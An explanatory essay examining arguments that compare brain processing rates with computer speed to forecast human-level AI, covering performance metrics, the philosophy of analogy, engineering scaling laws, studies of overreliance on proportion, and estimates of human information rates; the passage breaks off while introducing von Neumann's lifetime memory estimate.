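# Comparing Human Thought with Computer Speed: What the Analogy Shows About Machine Capability

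## The argument and the terms it uses

People who compare human thought with computer speed take a rate for the human brain and a rate for a machine, and draw a conclusion about the machine from the ratio. The rate may be operations per second, bits per second, the frequency at which nerve cells fire, or the time a person needs for a task. People have made such comparisons since the first electronic computers, often to forecast when machines will match human intelligence. In a typical forecast from 1994, Eder wrote that the human brain had about a million times the raw power of the computers of the day, that computer capacity doubled every two years or so, and that computers would therefore be as powerful as brains in about 40 years. The arithmetic is correct, since 20 doublings take 40 years and multiply capacity by 1,048,576. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a post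 on the forum LessWrong that quotes Eder, objects that such forecasters very rarely try to show why a computer with the brain's memory or operations per second would be intelligent.

### The standard form

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. System A works at rate r and has ability C.
2. System B works at rate k × r, where k is at least 1.
3. Therefore B has ability C; or B does what A does, k times faster; or B is k times as capable as A.

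Writers often slide from one ending of line 3 to another, although each ending needs its own support.

The conclusion that B has ability C requires the premise that a high enough rate was the only thing missing, so that any system with rate r and whatever else is easy to obtain would have C. Eder's forecast needs this premise. Once k reaches 1, a larger k does not strengthen the argument. A reply under the LessWrong post defends the more modest premise that if hardware had stayed at its 1970s level, even the best programs for human-level AI that people could find might have needed too much computing to be practical. That is plausible, but it makes speed necessary for the ability without settling what else the ability requires.

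The conclusion that B does A's work k times faster assumes that B can do the work at all, that B needs about as many steps as A, and that the rate being compared is the rate of the steps that limit how soon the work is finished. Sometimes all three assumptions hold. For example, a processor running the same program finishes in half the time if its clock speed doubles and its memory keeps up. But the conclusion applies only to the task being compared. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, points out in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that computers calculated enormously faster than people for decades, but people declined to call this intelligence because the ability was so narrow.

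"k times as capable" also requires a scale of ability with a unit and a zero, so that doubling means something. One can build such a scale for a narrow job (letters sorted per hour, say), but it measures little besides speed. General intelligence has no agreed scale. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, contrasts it with distance and time on this point, while still arguing that AI is about to overtake people. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, foresees machines 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. Without an agreed scale, it is hard to say what observation would distinguish 10,000 from 1,000.

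All three conclusions fail in the following invented case. Two machines answer calls to a telephone directory service. The directory lists a million names in alphabetical order, and callers hang up after ten seconds. The halving machine checks 10 names per second. It looks at the middle name, works out which half of the list holds the wanted name, discards the other half and repeats. It never needs more than 20 checks, so it answers every caller within 2 seconds. The scanning machine checks 10,000 names per second but can only read from the beginning. It reads 100,000 names before the caller hangs up, so if callers ask for all names equally often, it answers one in ten. If callers waited, it would take 50 seconds on average.

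The scanning machine's rate is 1,000 times higher, but it takes about 25 times as long to find an entry and can't answer callers in time, so nobody running the service would call it a thousand times as capable. Shuffling the directory, however, would make the halving machine useless without affecting the scanning machine. Rate therefore matters, but only together with what each check achieves and the job at hand.

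A computer's peak speed can mislead buyers because it assumes the mix of instructions that the processor runs fastest, even if no useful program contains that mix. In February 1989 Intel announced its i860 processor with a claimed peak of 100 million floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers) per second. A competing computer built around the R3000 processor had a peak of about 16 million. According to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to Patterson and Hennessy's textbook on computer design, buyers comparing these peaks might have expected the i860 to be more than five times as fast. On standard test programs, the R3000 machine was about 15% faster.

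### Neurons and processors

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down a long fiber to synapses, the neuron's junctions with other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage in the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with the past activity of both neurons.

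This outline follows Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith also lists signals that the outline omits, including chemicals that diffuse widely between cells and direct electrical connections between neurons. It is unsettled how much these contribute to thinking, so a count of spikes may or may not capture most of what matters.

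A digital processor is easier to describe. Its clock is a regular electrical tick that paces the work, and an instruction is one elementary command, such as "add these two numbers." An instruction may take several ticks. The University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* (2025) gives the time for a program as a product:

time = number of instructions × ticks per instruction × length of one tick

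A processor that runs at 3 billion clock ticks per second and needs 2 ticks per instruction takes 0.67 seconds to run a billion instructions. A processor with a slower clock, at 2 billion ticks per second, takes only 0.60 seconds if it needs 1.2 ticks per instruction.

Counting instructions instead of ticks corrects that comparison. The usual measure was once MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and the two processors score 1,500 and 1,667, which ranks them correctly. But MIPS can also mislead. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides (2002), two compilers (software that turns a programmer's text into instructions) produce different versions of the same program for one machine. One version runs 100 million instructions in 10 seconds, a rate of 10 MIPS. The other runs 180 million in 15 seconds, or 12 MIPS. The slower version has the higher rate because it runs 80 million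 unnecessary instructions. Since instruction counts can mislead even for two versions of one program on one machine, comparing operation counts between a brain and a computer needs at least as much care.

AI researchers now mostly measure computer speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent. The measure suits AI programs because they mostly do this kind of arithmetic. It leaves out memory and data transfer speed, and Carlsmith warns that arithmetic units sit idle when either is insufficient.

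### Throughput, latency and training

A single figure for speed may refer to either throughput or latency. Throughput is the amount of work finished per second, including work done in parallel, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators who each take an hour per page, while a rival working alone takes six minutes per page. The agency's throughput is 100 pages an hour and the rival's is 10, so the agency would finish a 1,000-page job in 10 hours and the rival would need 100. The rival would still be faster for a single page, because the agency's other 99 translators can't speed up the one working on it.

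Now suppose that nobody can begin a page of the 1,000-page job before seeing the finished translation of the previous page. Each page is now a serial step, one that cannot start until the step before it ends. The agency now takes 1,000 hours, and the rival still takes 100. The agency's throughput on independent pages is unchanged, but it no longer predicts who finishes first. Like the agency, the brain has many slow units working at the same time, so either the brain or a computer can appear faster, depending on whether one compares single parts or totals.

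Modern AI requires a further distinction between training a model and running it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over a huge set of examples or trials until it performs well, and running it means using the finished model once. Carlsmith estimates that ResNet-152, an image-recognition model, takes about 10^10 operations to classify one image and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer that performed 10^10 operations per second could classify an image every second but would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to train the model. Estimates of the brain's rate concern running, so a machine that reaches the estimate might be fast enough to run a humanlike model but far too slow to train one.

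### The steps of a full argument

To get from a measurement on people to a date for human-level machines, the argument has to take six steps.

1. Measure the human: find a rate for a person, a nerve cell or a piece of brain.
2. Convert to machine units: decide how many machine operations equal one spike, or one unit of brain tissue. That number is the conversion factor.
3. Scale from part to whole: multiply up from the piece to the entire brain.
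4. Compare speeds: divide the machine's rate by the brain's, which gives k.
5. Infer ability: pass from k to one of the three conclusions.
6. Predict a date: extend the trend in machine rates to the year in which k reaches 1.

Few authors take all six steps in order. Some begin with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up the machine's operations instead of the neurons'. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made the best-known estimate of this kind. Others stop early. Powell's *Condensed energy and channeled brute force* divides the 50 megawatts that a mid-sized AI data center draws by the brain's 20 watts and gets 2.5 million brains. Powell uses this correct comparison of electricity use to support the view that recent AI successes in mathematics reflect brute force more than intelligence. Concluding that the data center thinks as much as 2.5 million people would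 mean adding step 5 without any support for it.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. An exact count of spikes is of little use if the conversion factor is off by a factor of a thousand, and a correct total for the brain doesn't show whether anyone can write the software. Even if the inference about ability is sound, the predicted year will be wrong if computers stop improving at the expected pace.

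The failures also differ in how they affect the forecast. Errors in conversion and scaling multiply, so a hundredfold underestimate at each makes the brain's total ten thousand times too small. If capacity doubles every two years, that moves the forecast by about 27 years, which is serious but finite. A mistake at step 5 can't be converted into years this way, because if the machine lacks something other than speed, more speed may never supply it. None of this is evidence that a given machine is incapable, but someone has to establish its ability in another way, most obviously by giving it the task.

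### Turing and von Neumann

The comparison is about as old as the electronic computer, and Turing (1950), one of the first to make it, used it cautiously. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asked what a digital computer would need to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and listed adequate storage, sufficient speed and a suitable program as separate requirements. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned toward the low end and thought 10^9 would be enough for the conversation. Machine parts that could be considered analogues of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover losses elsewhere, but did not infer any ability from it.

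That left the program, which Turing considered the main problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that, at that rate, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. Their output would come to about 10^9 digits, the same as his storage figure. He wanted a quicker method and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, he said that existing computers might well be fast enough but probably lacked the storage, and that nobody yet knew how to program one to behave like a brain. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

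John von Neumann, the mathematician whose designs shaped the early computers, compared the number of parts in brains and machines as well as their speed. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he compared roughly 10^10 neurons with the 10^4 vacuum tubes that served as switches in a large machine at the time, and estimated that a tube was somewhat over a thousand times faster than a neuron. On those figures, the brain can still do more in total because it has a million times as many parts. He extended the comparison to transistors in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished manuscript published in 1958, after his death. He wrote it for lectures at Yale that he never gave, as MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* recounts.

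Turing had also written that anyone who wanted real similarities between a brain and a computer should look for "mathematical analogies of function." Many people were impressed that both are electrical, but he thought this a "very superficial similarity." Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, yet it was equivalent in principle to the electronic machine at Manchester, which would have run about 100 times faster.

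## What an analogy needs before it can support a number

Turing argued that although brains and computers both use electricity, this does not explain what either can do. Philosophers who study analogy have tried to work out when a shared feature is relevant to a conclusion. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, the difference between cells and transistors does not rule out comparing a brain with a computer. The comparison depends on how speed relates to ability in each.

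### How philosophers judge arguments from analogy

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. Because the two share some features, the arguer concludes that the target also has a further feature of the source. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis.

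Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out such arguments in two columns in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The brain argument looks like this in her layout:

| | Human brain (source) | Computer (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Performs r operations per second | Performs r operations per second |
| Inferred feature | Thinks at human level | May think at human level |

The table's rows show what Hesse called horizontal relations, the similarities and differences between the two systems, and its columns show vertical relations, which connect the features within each system. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, so the brain argument would need the brain's rate to be a cause of its thinking. Even a perfect match between the two rates can't show that. Hesse also ruled out an analogy if the target is known to lack something essential to the source. For example,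 early theories of heat drew on the flow of fluids. Physicists later found that heat can turn into work, so the amount of heat doesn't stay fixed as a fluid's does, and in Hesse's view this made the analogy unacceptable.

Bartha considers the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including color, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin predicted that they would attract lightning too. His argument was reasonable, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. Bartha instead requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. This connection may be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be no critical difference,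 meaning a known difference that would break the connection in the target.

Adding similarities doesn't necessarily make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold works against life. Similarly, Eder could have added that brains and computers both store memories and send electrical signals, but this wouldn't have made his forecast more secure. He needed to explain how the brain's rate contributes to thinking, and to give some reason to believe that the computer would have whatever else his explanation relied on.

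John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each inference rests on a particular fact about the systems, which people have to establish case by case. One of his examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow, and merge with it, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. Norton points out that the comparison didn't have to be with the Earth. A head turning in lantern light would have worked as well, because the nose lights up first. The inference depends on the fact that the dark patches are shadows cast by straight rays. Galileo also used that fact to calculate heights of up to four miles, from the right triangle formed by a newly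 lit peak, the edge of the sunlight and the Moon's center.

An analogy may also give a good number for one quantity and a bad one for another. In the 1930s physicists modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. The model implies that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. The value for the common form of uranium is about 35.5, which is close enough to the limit to explain why it is prone to splitting. But when the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf used the model to calculate the energy levels of nuclei, the results were too far apart. They found the error by comparing the predictions with measurements, and could not have found it by counting the similarities between nuclei and drops.

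The case most like a brain comparison is the Reynolds analogy, which engineers use for fluids flowing through tubes. Friction with the wall takes momentum from a hot gas, and the cooler wall takes heat from it. If the same process carries both to the wall, then

f / 8 = St

where f measures the loss to friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the transfer of heat. Friction is easy to work out from a drop in pressure, whereas heat transfer is hard to measure, so engineers would like to calculate the second from the first. Tests showed that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Engineers therefore know where they can use it. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for the step from a brain's rate to a machine's ability.

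Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula for analogies. But an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Norton's account gives little guidance when the underlying fact is unclear or is itself in dispute, as it was with Reid's planets. In a reply to Bartha and other critics, Norton maintains that a pattern of inference succeeds only where the world happens to suit it, and that whether it does is a factual question. For the brain argument, Norton would want to know what fact links rate to ability before accepting any inference, while Bartha could accept the idea as worth investigating. Under either position, a ratio of rates needs more support before it can be treated as a ratio of abilities.

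### Three conditions for scaling a rate

In the 1980s, Davies and Russell suggested that an analogy becomes a valid deduction if one knows everything the inferred feature depends on. If a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history, two cars that match on all six must have the same value. An argument from rates is harder to support because the two systems differ in rate, the feature that is supposed to matter. It requires knowing what performance depends on and how performance changes with the rate.

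Suppose system A completes r units of work per second (ticks, checks or spikes, say) and each unit contributes an amount w to the result. Its performance is w × r. System B completes k × r units per second, each contributing v. Dividing B's performance by A's gives

k × (v / w)

which equals k only if v and w are equal. The formula also assumes that nothing else holds either system back and that a unit's contribution doesn't change as the rate goes up. Linear scaling, which takes k times the rate to give k times the result, therefore needs three conditions.

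1. The unit does the same work in both systems.
2. The rate is what limits performance.
3. Performance rises in proportion to the rate over the range used.

The two directory machines from earlier show how each requirement can fail. Their checks are not the same unit, because one check by the halving machine usually rules out far more names than one by the other machine. Suppose also that the telephone exchange puts through only one caller every five seconds. The halving machine answers within two seconds, so its rate is no longer the limit, and a faster version would serve no more callers.

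Whether performance rises in proportion to speed depends partly on what counts as performance. One measure is the size of the largest directory a machine can search in a fixed time. Doubling the scanning machine's speed doubles that size. Doubling the halving machine's speed from 20 checks to 40 raises it from about a million names to about a trillion, which is about 500,000 times what linear scaling would predict. Linear scaling can also overestimate the improvement, as it does when more computing power brings diminishing returns.

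### Two cases that work

Two processors have the same design, but one has a clock that ticks 2 billion times per second and the other has one that ticks 3 billion times. Both run a program of 12 billion instructions that needs 1.5 ticks per instruction and keeps all its data in the processor's own fast memory. The program takes 18 billion ticks on either machine, which is 9 seconds on the slower one and 6 on the faster. A clock that is 1.5 times as fast runs the program 1.5 times as fast because each tick does the same amount of work on both machines, only the clock limits the program's speed, and the number of ticks stays fixed.

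If the program instead spends 3 of its 9 seconds waiting for main memory, which is equally fast in both machines, the faster processor only cuts the other 6 seconds to 4. The program then finishes in 7 seconds, a speedup of about 1.29 times. No increase in clock speed could bring the total below 3 seconds.

Ship designers scale between systems that differ much more. In the University of Iowa's *Quiz 12* (2010), engineering students have to work out how to test a 35-meter ship by pulling a 1-meter model through a tank of water. If the ship is meant to cruise at 10 meters per second, linear scaling would give the model a thirty-fifth of that speed, about 0.29 meters per second, and the test would be useless.

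The reason is that much of a ship's resistance comes from making waves. In deep water, the waves that keep pace with a hull moving at speed V have a length of 2πV²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the model to make the same pattern of waves as the ship, the waves must be the same fraction of the hull's length L, so V²/(gL) has to be the same for both. Engineers use the square root of this quantity, the Froude number, which also appears in ITTC's *Resistance tests*, an international procedure for towing tanks:

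Fr = V / √(gL)

Gravity is the same in the tank as at sea, so speed must scale with the square root of length. The model should move at 10/√35, or about 1.7 meters per second. The ship's waves are then about 64 meters long and the model's about 1.8 meters, in both cases 1.8 times the length of the hull.

According to Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods*, wave resistance at matching speeds grows with the cube of length. One newton of wave resistance on the model therefore corresponds to 35³, or about 43,000, newtons on the ship, whereas linear scaling would predict only 35.

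Friction between hull and water follows neither rule. It depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the water's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density). In the same water, the model's Reynolds number is about 200 times smaller than the ship's, and matching it would take a liquid with about a two-hundredth of the kinematic viscosity. Wassgren (2016), in *Dimensional Analysis*, describes the usual compromise of matching the Froude number and correcting for the difference in Reynolds number by calculation. Engineers measure the model's total resistance, subtract its calculated friction, scale up the remainder and add the ship's calculated friction. The correction matters because the ITTC formula gives this model a friction coefficient about 2.4 times the ship's.

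William Froude, an English engineer, worked out the method in the nineteenth century. He began by towing models 3, 6 and 12 feet long on the River Dart, according to RINA's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics*. He then had to show that the results applied to real ships. Scientific American reports that the resistance of the full-size naval vessel *Greyhound* under tow agreed very closely with the prediction from a small model.

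So scaling between very different systems can be reliable without being linear, if a theory supplies the rule and someone checks it at full size. Comparisons between brains and computers have no equivalent of the Froude number. No theory yet identifies the quantity that a brain and a machine would have to share to have the same ability, and a linear rule is just the easiest one to write down.

### How readily people assume proportion

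Proportionality is also the rule that comes to mind first. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2004), in *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality*, tested 729 pupils in grades 2 to 6 at three Flemish schools. Pupils from grade 3 up solved ten word problems, and second graders solved the five easiest. Proportional reasoning gave the right answer to only two of the ten. One of the other eight said that three towels on a clothesline dry in 12 hours and asked how long six towels take.

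Pupils gave the proportional answer to these eight problems 38.5% of the time. The figure rose from 24.1% in grade 2 to 46.1% in grade 5, then fell to 39.1% in grade 6. In grade 5, 82.4% of pupils gave the proportional answer to the towel problem. Correct answers to the problems that really were proportional rose from 53.9% in grade 3 to 94.9% in grade 6. So up to grade 5, as pupils got better at solving proportional problems, they also used proportion more often where it didn't apply.

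Adults make the same mistake. Van Dooren and colleagues cite a study by Cramer, Post and Currier (1993) in which 33 trainee teachers tried to work out a problem about two equally fast runners, Sue and Julie. Sue started first and had run 9 laps when Julie had run 3, and the problem was to find how many laps Sue had run when Julie had run 15. The answer is 21, because Sue stays six laps ahead, but 32 of the 33 reasoned proportionally, which gives 45.

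A problem used in other studies is even closer to computer speed. It gives John's best time for 100 meters as 17 seconds and asks how long he would take to run a kilometer. Over 90% of pupils at the end of primary school answered 170 seconds. The rate is correct for 100 meters, but John couldn't keep it up for a kilometer. Some pupils may have known this. Other researchers found that pupils sometimes use proportion even when they recognize that it doesn't fit a problem, because they think every problem calls for a numerical answer.

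The error is hard to correct. In *Students' Overreliance on Linearity*, Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005) told 93 sixth graders that painting a square ceiling with sides of 3 meters takes 15 minutes, and asked how long one with sides of 6 meters would take. The larger ceiling has four times the area, but 72 pupils doubled the time. Two days later the researchers interviewed these 72 in three groups of 24. They asked each pupil how many tiles would cover a dollhouse floor with sides three times as long as those of a floor that took 4 tiles. In the group that had only a written problem, 21 pupils answered linearly (12 tiles instead of 36). In the group that also had a drawing, 8 did, and in the group that handled real floors and tiles, 2 did. But a day or two later, 17 of the 20 pupils who had succeeded with real tiles went back to the linear answer on another written problem.

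Making their own drawing can lead students to solve fewer problems correctly. In *When Can Making a Drawing Hinder Problem Solving?*, Krawitz and Schukajlow (2020) gave German students in grades 9 to 11 geometry problems about scaled figures. Students told to draw the scaled figure got 28.6% right, compared with 47.6% for those not told to draw. Drawing probably focused them on the sides, which scale linearly, when the problem was about area or volume. In two other experiments, Gillard, Van Dooren and colleagues gave people problems where proportional reasoning fails. People who were short of time or had a second task to do gave more proportional answers and fewer correct ones. People seem to fall back on proportion when they can't think a problem through.

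Most of these people were children solving school problems, and none of them was forecasting the future of computers. The studies can't show that a particular forecast is wrong, but they are a reason not to trust a forecast more because its linear step looks obvious.

### What a weak analogy can still do

Requiring a tested theory would rule out a good deal of useful reasoning. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds and found that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Researchers had previously seen this effect only with morphine, so Schaumann guessed that meperidine might relieve pain as morphine does. He had no theory connecting the curved tails to pain relief, but tests on animals and then on people showed that he was right.

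Arguments from analogy work best when they claim little. Reid said only that it was "not unreasonable" to think that other planets had inhabitants. Darwin wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree," then asked how many facts natural selection could explain. But even modest claims can be disputed. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because its conclusion was so weak, while John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the other planets.

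An analogy is hard to describe in terms of probability because it usually rearranges facts that people already know. It is not new evidence, so it shouldn't change their minds the way an experiment does. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that its role comes earlier, in showing that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. That starting probability can greatly affect what people should conclude from later evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is 100 times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 should now give the hypothesis a probability of about 9%, while someone who started at 1 in 100 should give it about 50%.

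Defenders of the brain comparison can use the same reasoning. Estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s are crude, but if one computer falls a million times short of them and another matches them, it is reasonable to think the second is somewhat more likely to be able to support humanlike thinking. How much more likely is a matter of judgment. A forecaster who wants to derive a particular year, or a multiple like Son's 10,000, would still have to show that the units are equivalent, that the rate is what limits ability, and that ability grows in proportion to it.

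## Measuring how much information a person handles per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements, from laboratory reaction tests to video game tournaments, and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is ten million times as fast.

### Turning behavior into bits

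A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When a person's possible actions differ in probability, the average number of bits per action is the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each action and the sum covers all of them. Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. If one of the eight is nearly certain, the entropy is close to zero, because an observer learns little by watching.

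Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. A typist who strikes a key in 91 milliseconds instead of 92 has still typed the same letter, so they treat the difference as noise and leave it out. An advanced typist copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. With 5 characters per word and about 1 bit per character, the rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

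The estimate of 1 bit per character comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who studied the predictability of English text in 1951. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits, and the same typist's rate would be almost 48 bits per second. But typists rely on the predictability of text and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Meister explained the result differently to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. He said the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

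The typist's fingers may be what limits the rate, so Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, which separates perception from movement. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube, which gives 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between inspecting and turning. If their hands were much slower than their perception, they would spend most of the time turning.

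Memory contests give similar numbers. One champion memorized a shuffled deck of cards at 17.7 bits per second, and another memorized 1,467 binary digits at 4.9. In laboratory tests from the 1950s, people pressed a key to show which of several lamps had lit up. Each extra bit of uncertainty about the lamp added about a fifth of a second to their reaction time, so they were handling about 5 bits per second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's table have higher rates than the lamp tests: following spoken English (13), reading (28 to 45), speaking (39) and recognizing objects (30 to 50).

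Zheng and Meister don't need an exact rate, because the gap that interests them is much larger than this tenfold spread. The voltage in a cone, one of the eye's color-sensing cells, has a range of about 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by about 1 millivolt. It can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for noisy channels converts these figures into a capacity of about 270 bits per second. Together, the 6 million cones in one eye have a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister think this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

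The size of the gap depends on where one measures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea pigs that, scaled up to a human eye, suggest the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. The retina has already compressed the image by that point. With this lower figure, the gap is about a million to one.

### The same activity at different rates

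Zheng and Meister's table lists 13 bits per second for following spoken English and 39 for speaking, although a listener who understands everything receives what the speaker sends. The two rates come from different methods. The listening rate combines a comfortable narration speed of 160 words per minute with Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. The speaking rate comes from a study of 17 languages that counted syllables and predicted each one using only the syllable before it. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that this method misses much of the redundancy in language and therefore gives too high a rate.

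Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, trained programs on 960 hours of English audiobooks to predict what comes next, then used them to calculate how many bits per second it would take to encode another 5.4 hours. A simple program that predicted each word from the two before it needed 31 bits per second. A small neural network needed 28, and a much larger language model, working from the written text instead of the sounds, needed 25. The recordings were the same each time, so the figure fell only because the predictions improved. Any figure for speech in bits per second therefore depends partly on the program used to make the predictions.

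The highest entry in the table also depends on an assumption. Viewers saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most of them could name two. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. If the choice were from 30,000 nouns, the rate would be about 60 bits per second for the same performance.

The amount of information people must process also depends on the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that the evidence for a constant human rate came from simple choices such as the lamp test. They studied tasks in which people continuously follow a target, and separated the movements people could plan from the corrections they made after surprises. The corrections contained more information when the task was harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity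 of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, isolated the ability to select what to process and estimated its limit at 3 to 4 bits per second. So 10 bits per second is a reasonable round number for deliberate tasks, but it is not a constant.

### The work that people don't notice

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate." But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

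Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second," a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and, in Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's view, carries most of a person's information.

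It is hard to say how much higher the rate would be. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates that posture carries about 465 bits per second. It gives each of 14 groups of joints 10 possible positions, worth 3.3 bits, and samples them 10 times per second. This calculation treats all positions as equally likely. A knee that is straight now will probably still be straight a tenth of a second later, and bodies move in familiar patterns, so the true entropy must be lower. Some of what remains is wobble that makes no difference to staying upright. But 10 positions per group is far too coarse for a gymnast. Any estimate depends on what the body's task is and how precisely it has to perform it.

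Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, reconciles Zheng and Meister's rate with Sauerbrei's objection by interpreting 10 bits per second as the rate at which people update their high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times per second which face to turn. Practiced movements, reflexes, touch and the mechanics of the cube then carry out the turn. That work is complicated and fast, but it serves a choice that has already been counted. The rate and the objection can both be right because they concern different parts of what a person does. Anyone comparing 10 bits per second with a machine's rate would then have to count only the machine's high-level choices.

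### One person, many ratings

People usually compare computers by operations instead of bits, and a person can be rated that way too. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) rated human step-by-step, general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. But he scaled up from programs that do the retina's job to estimate that matching everything the brain does would take 100 million MIPS. Carlsmith estimated about 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain, largely by counting the signals that pass through its synapses.

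| What is rated | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Deliberate behavior, such as typing | 10 bits per second |
| Cones in one eye | 1.6 billion bits per second |
| Step-by-step calculation | under 1 instruction per second |
| Everything the brain does, judged by matching programs | 100 trillion instructions per second |
| The brain as tissue | 10^15 FLOP/s |

Bits per second measure how much information gets through, while instructions per second and FLOP/s measure how much work a machine does, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful ratio. Even ratings in the same unit are far apart. The two in bits per second differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and Moravec's two by more than 100 trillion.

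Each rating has a use, but the choice among them can decide the outcome of a comparison. According to Moravec, a medium-sized computer of 1980 performed a million calculations per second. That made it more than a million times as fast as a person by his first rating, which applies to doing long sums, but 100 million times too slow by his second, which applies to running a program that sees, moves and talks. A forecaster who picks the second has to explain why a machine must match the brain's internal work, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic without it.

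The same thing happens when people compare a child's experience with the text used to train AI. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the largest training sets of text. At 10 bits per second, a child who never slept would take in only about 1.3 billion bits in four years. If each character of text takes up one byte and carries 1 bit of information, the text would contain about 20 trillion bits, roughly 16,000 times as much as the child took in. LeCun's figure counts everything that reaches the brain from the eyes, while the 10-bit rate counts what a person could report or act on. Neither figure shows which of these matters for learning, because that depends on how children learn.

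### A lifetime of memory

Multiplying a rate by a lifetime is a popular way to estimate how much a person remembers. Von Neumann assumed in the 1950s that each of the brain's 10^10 nerve cells receives about 14 impressions per second, worth one bit each, and that the brain never truly erases any of them. He took 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds, as a normal life:

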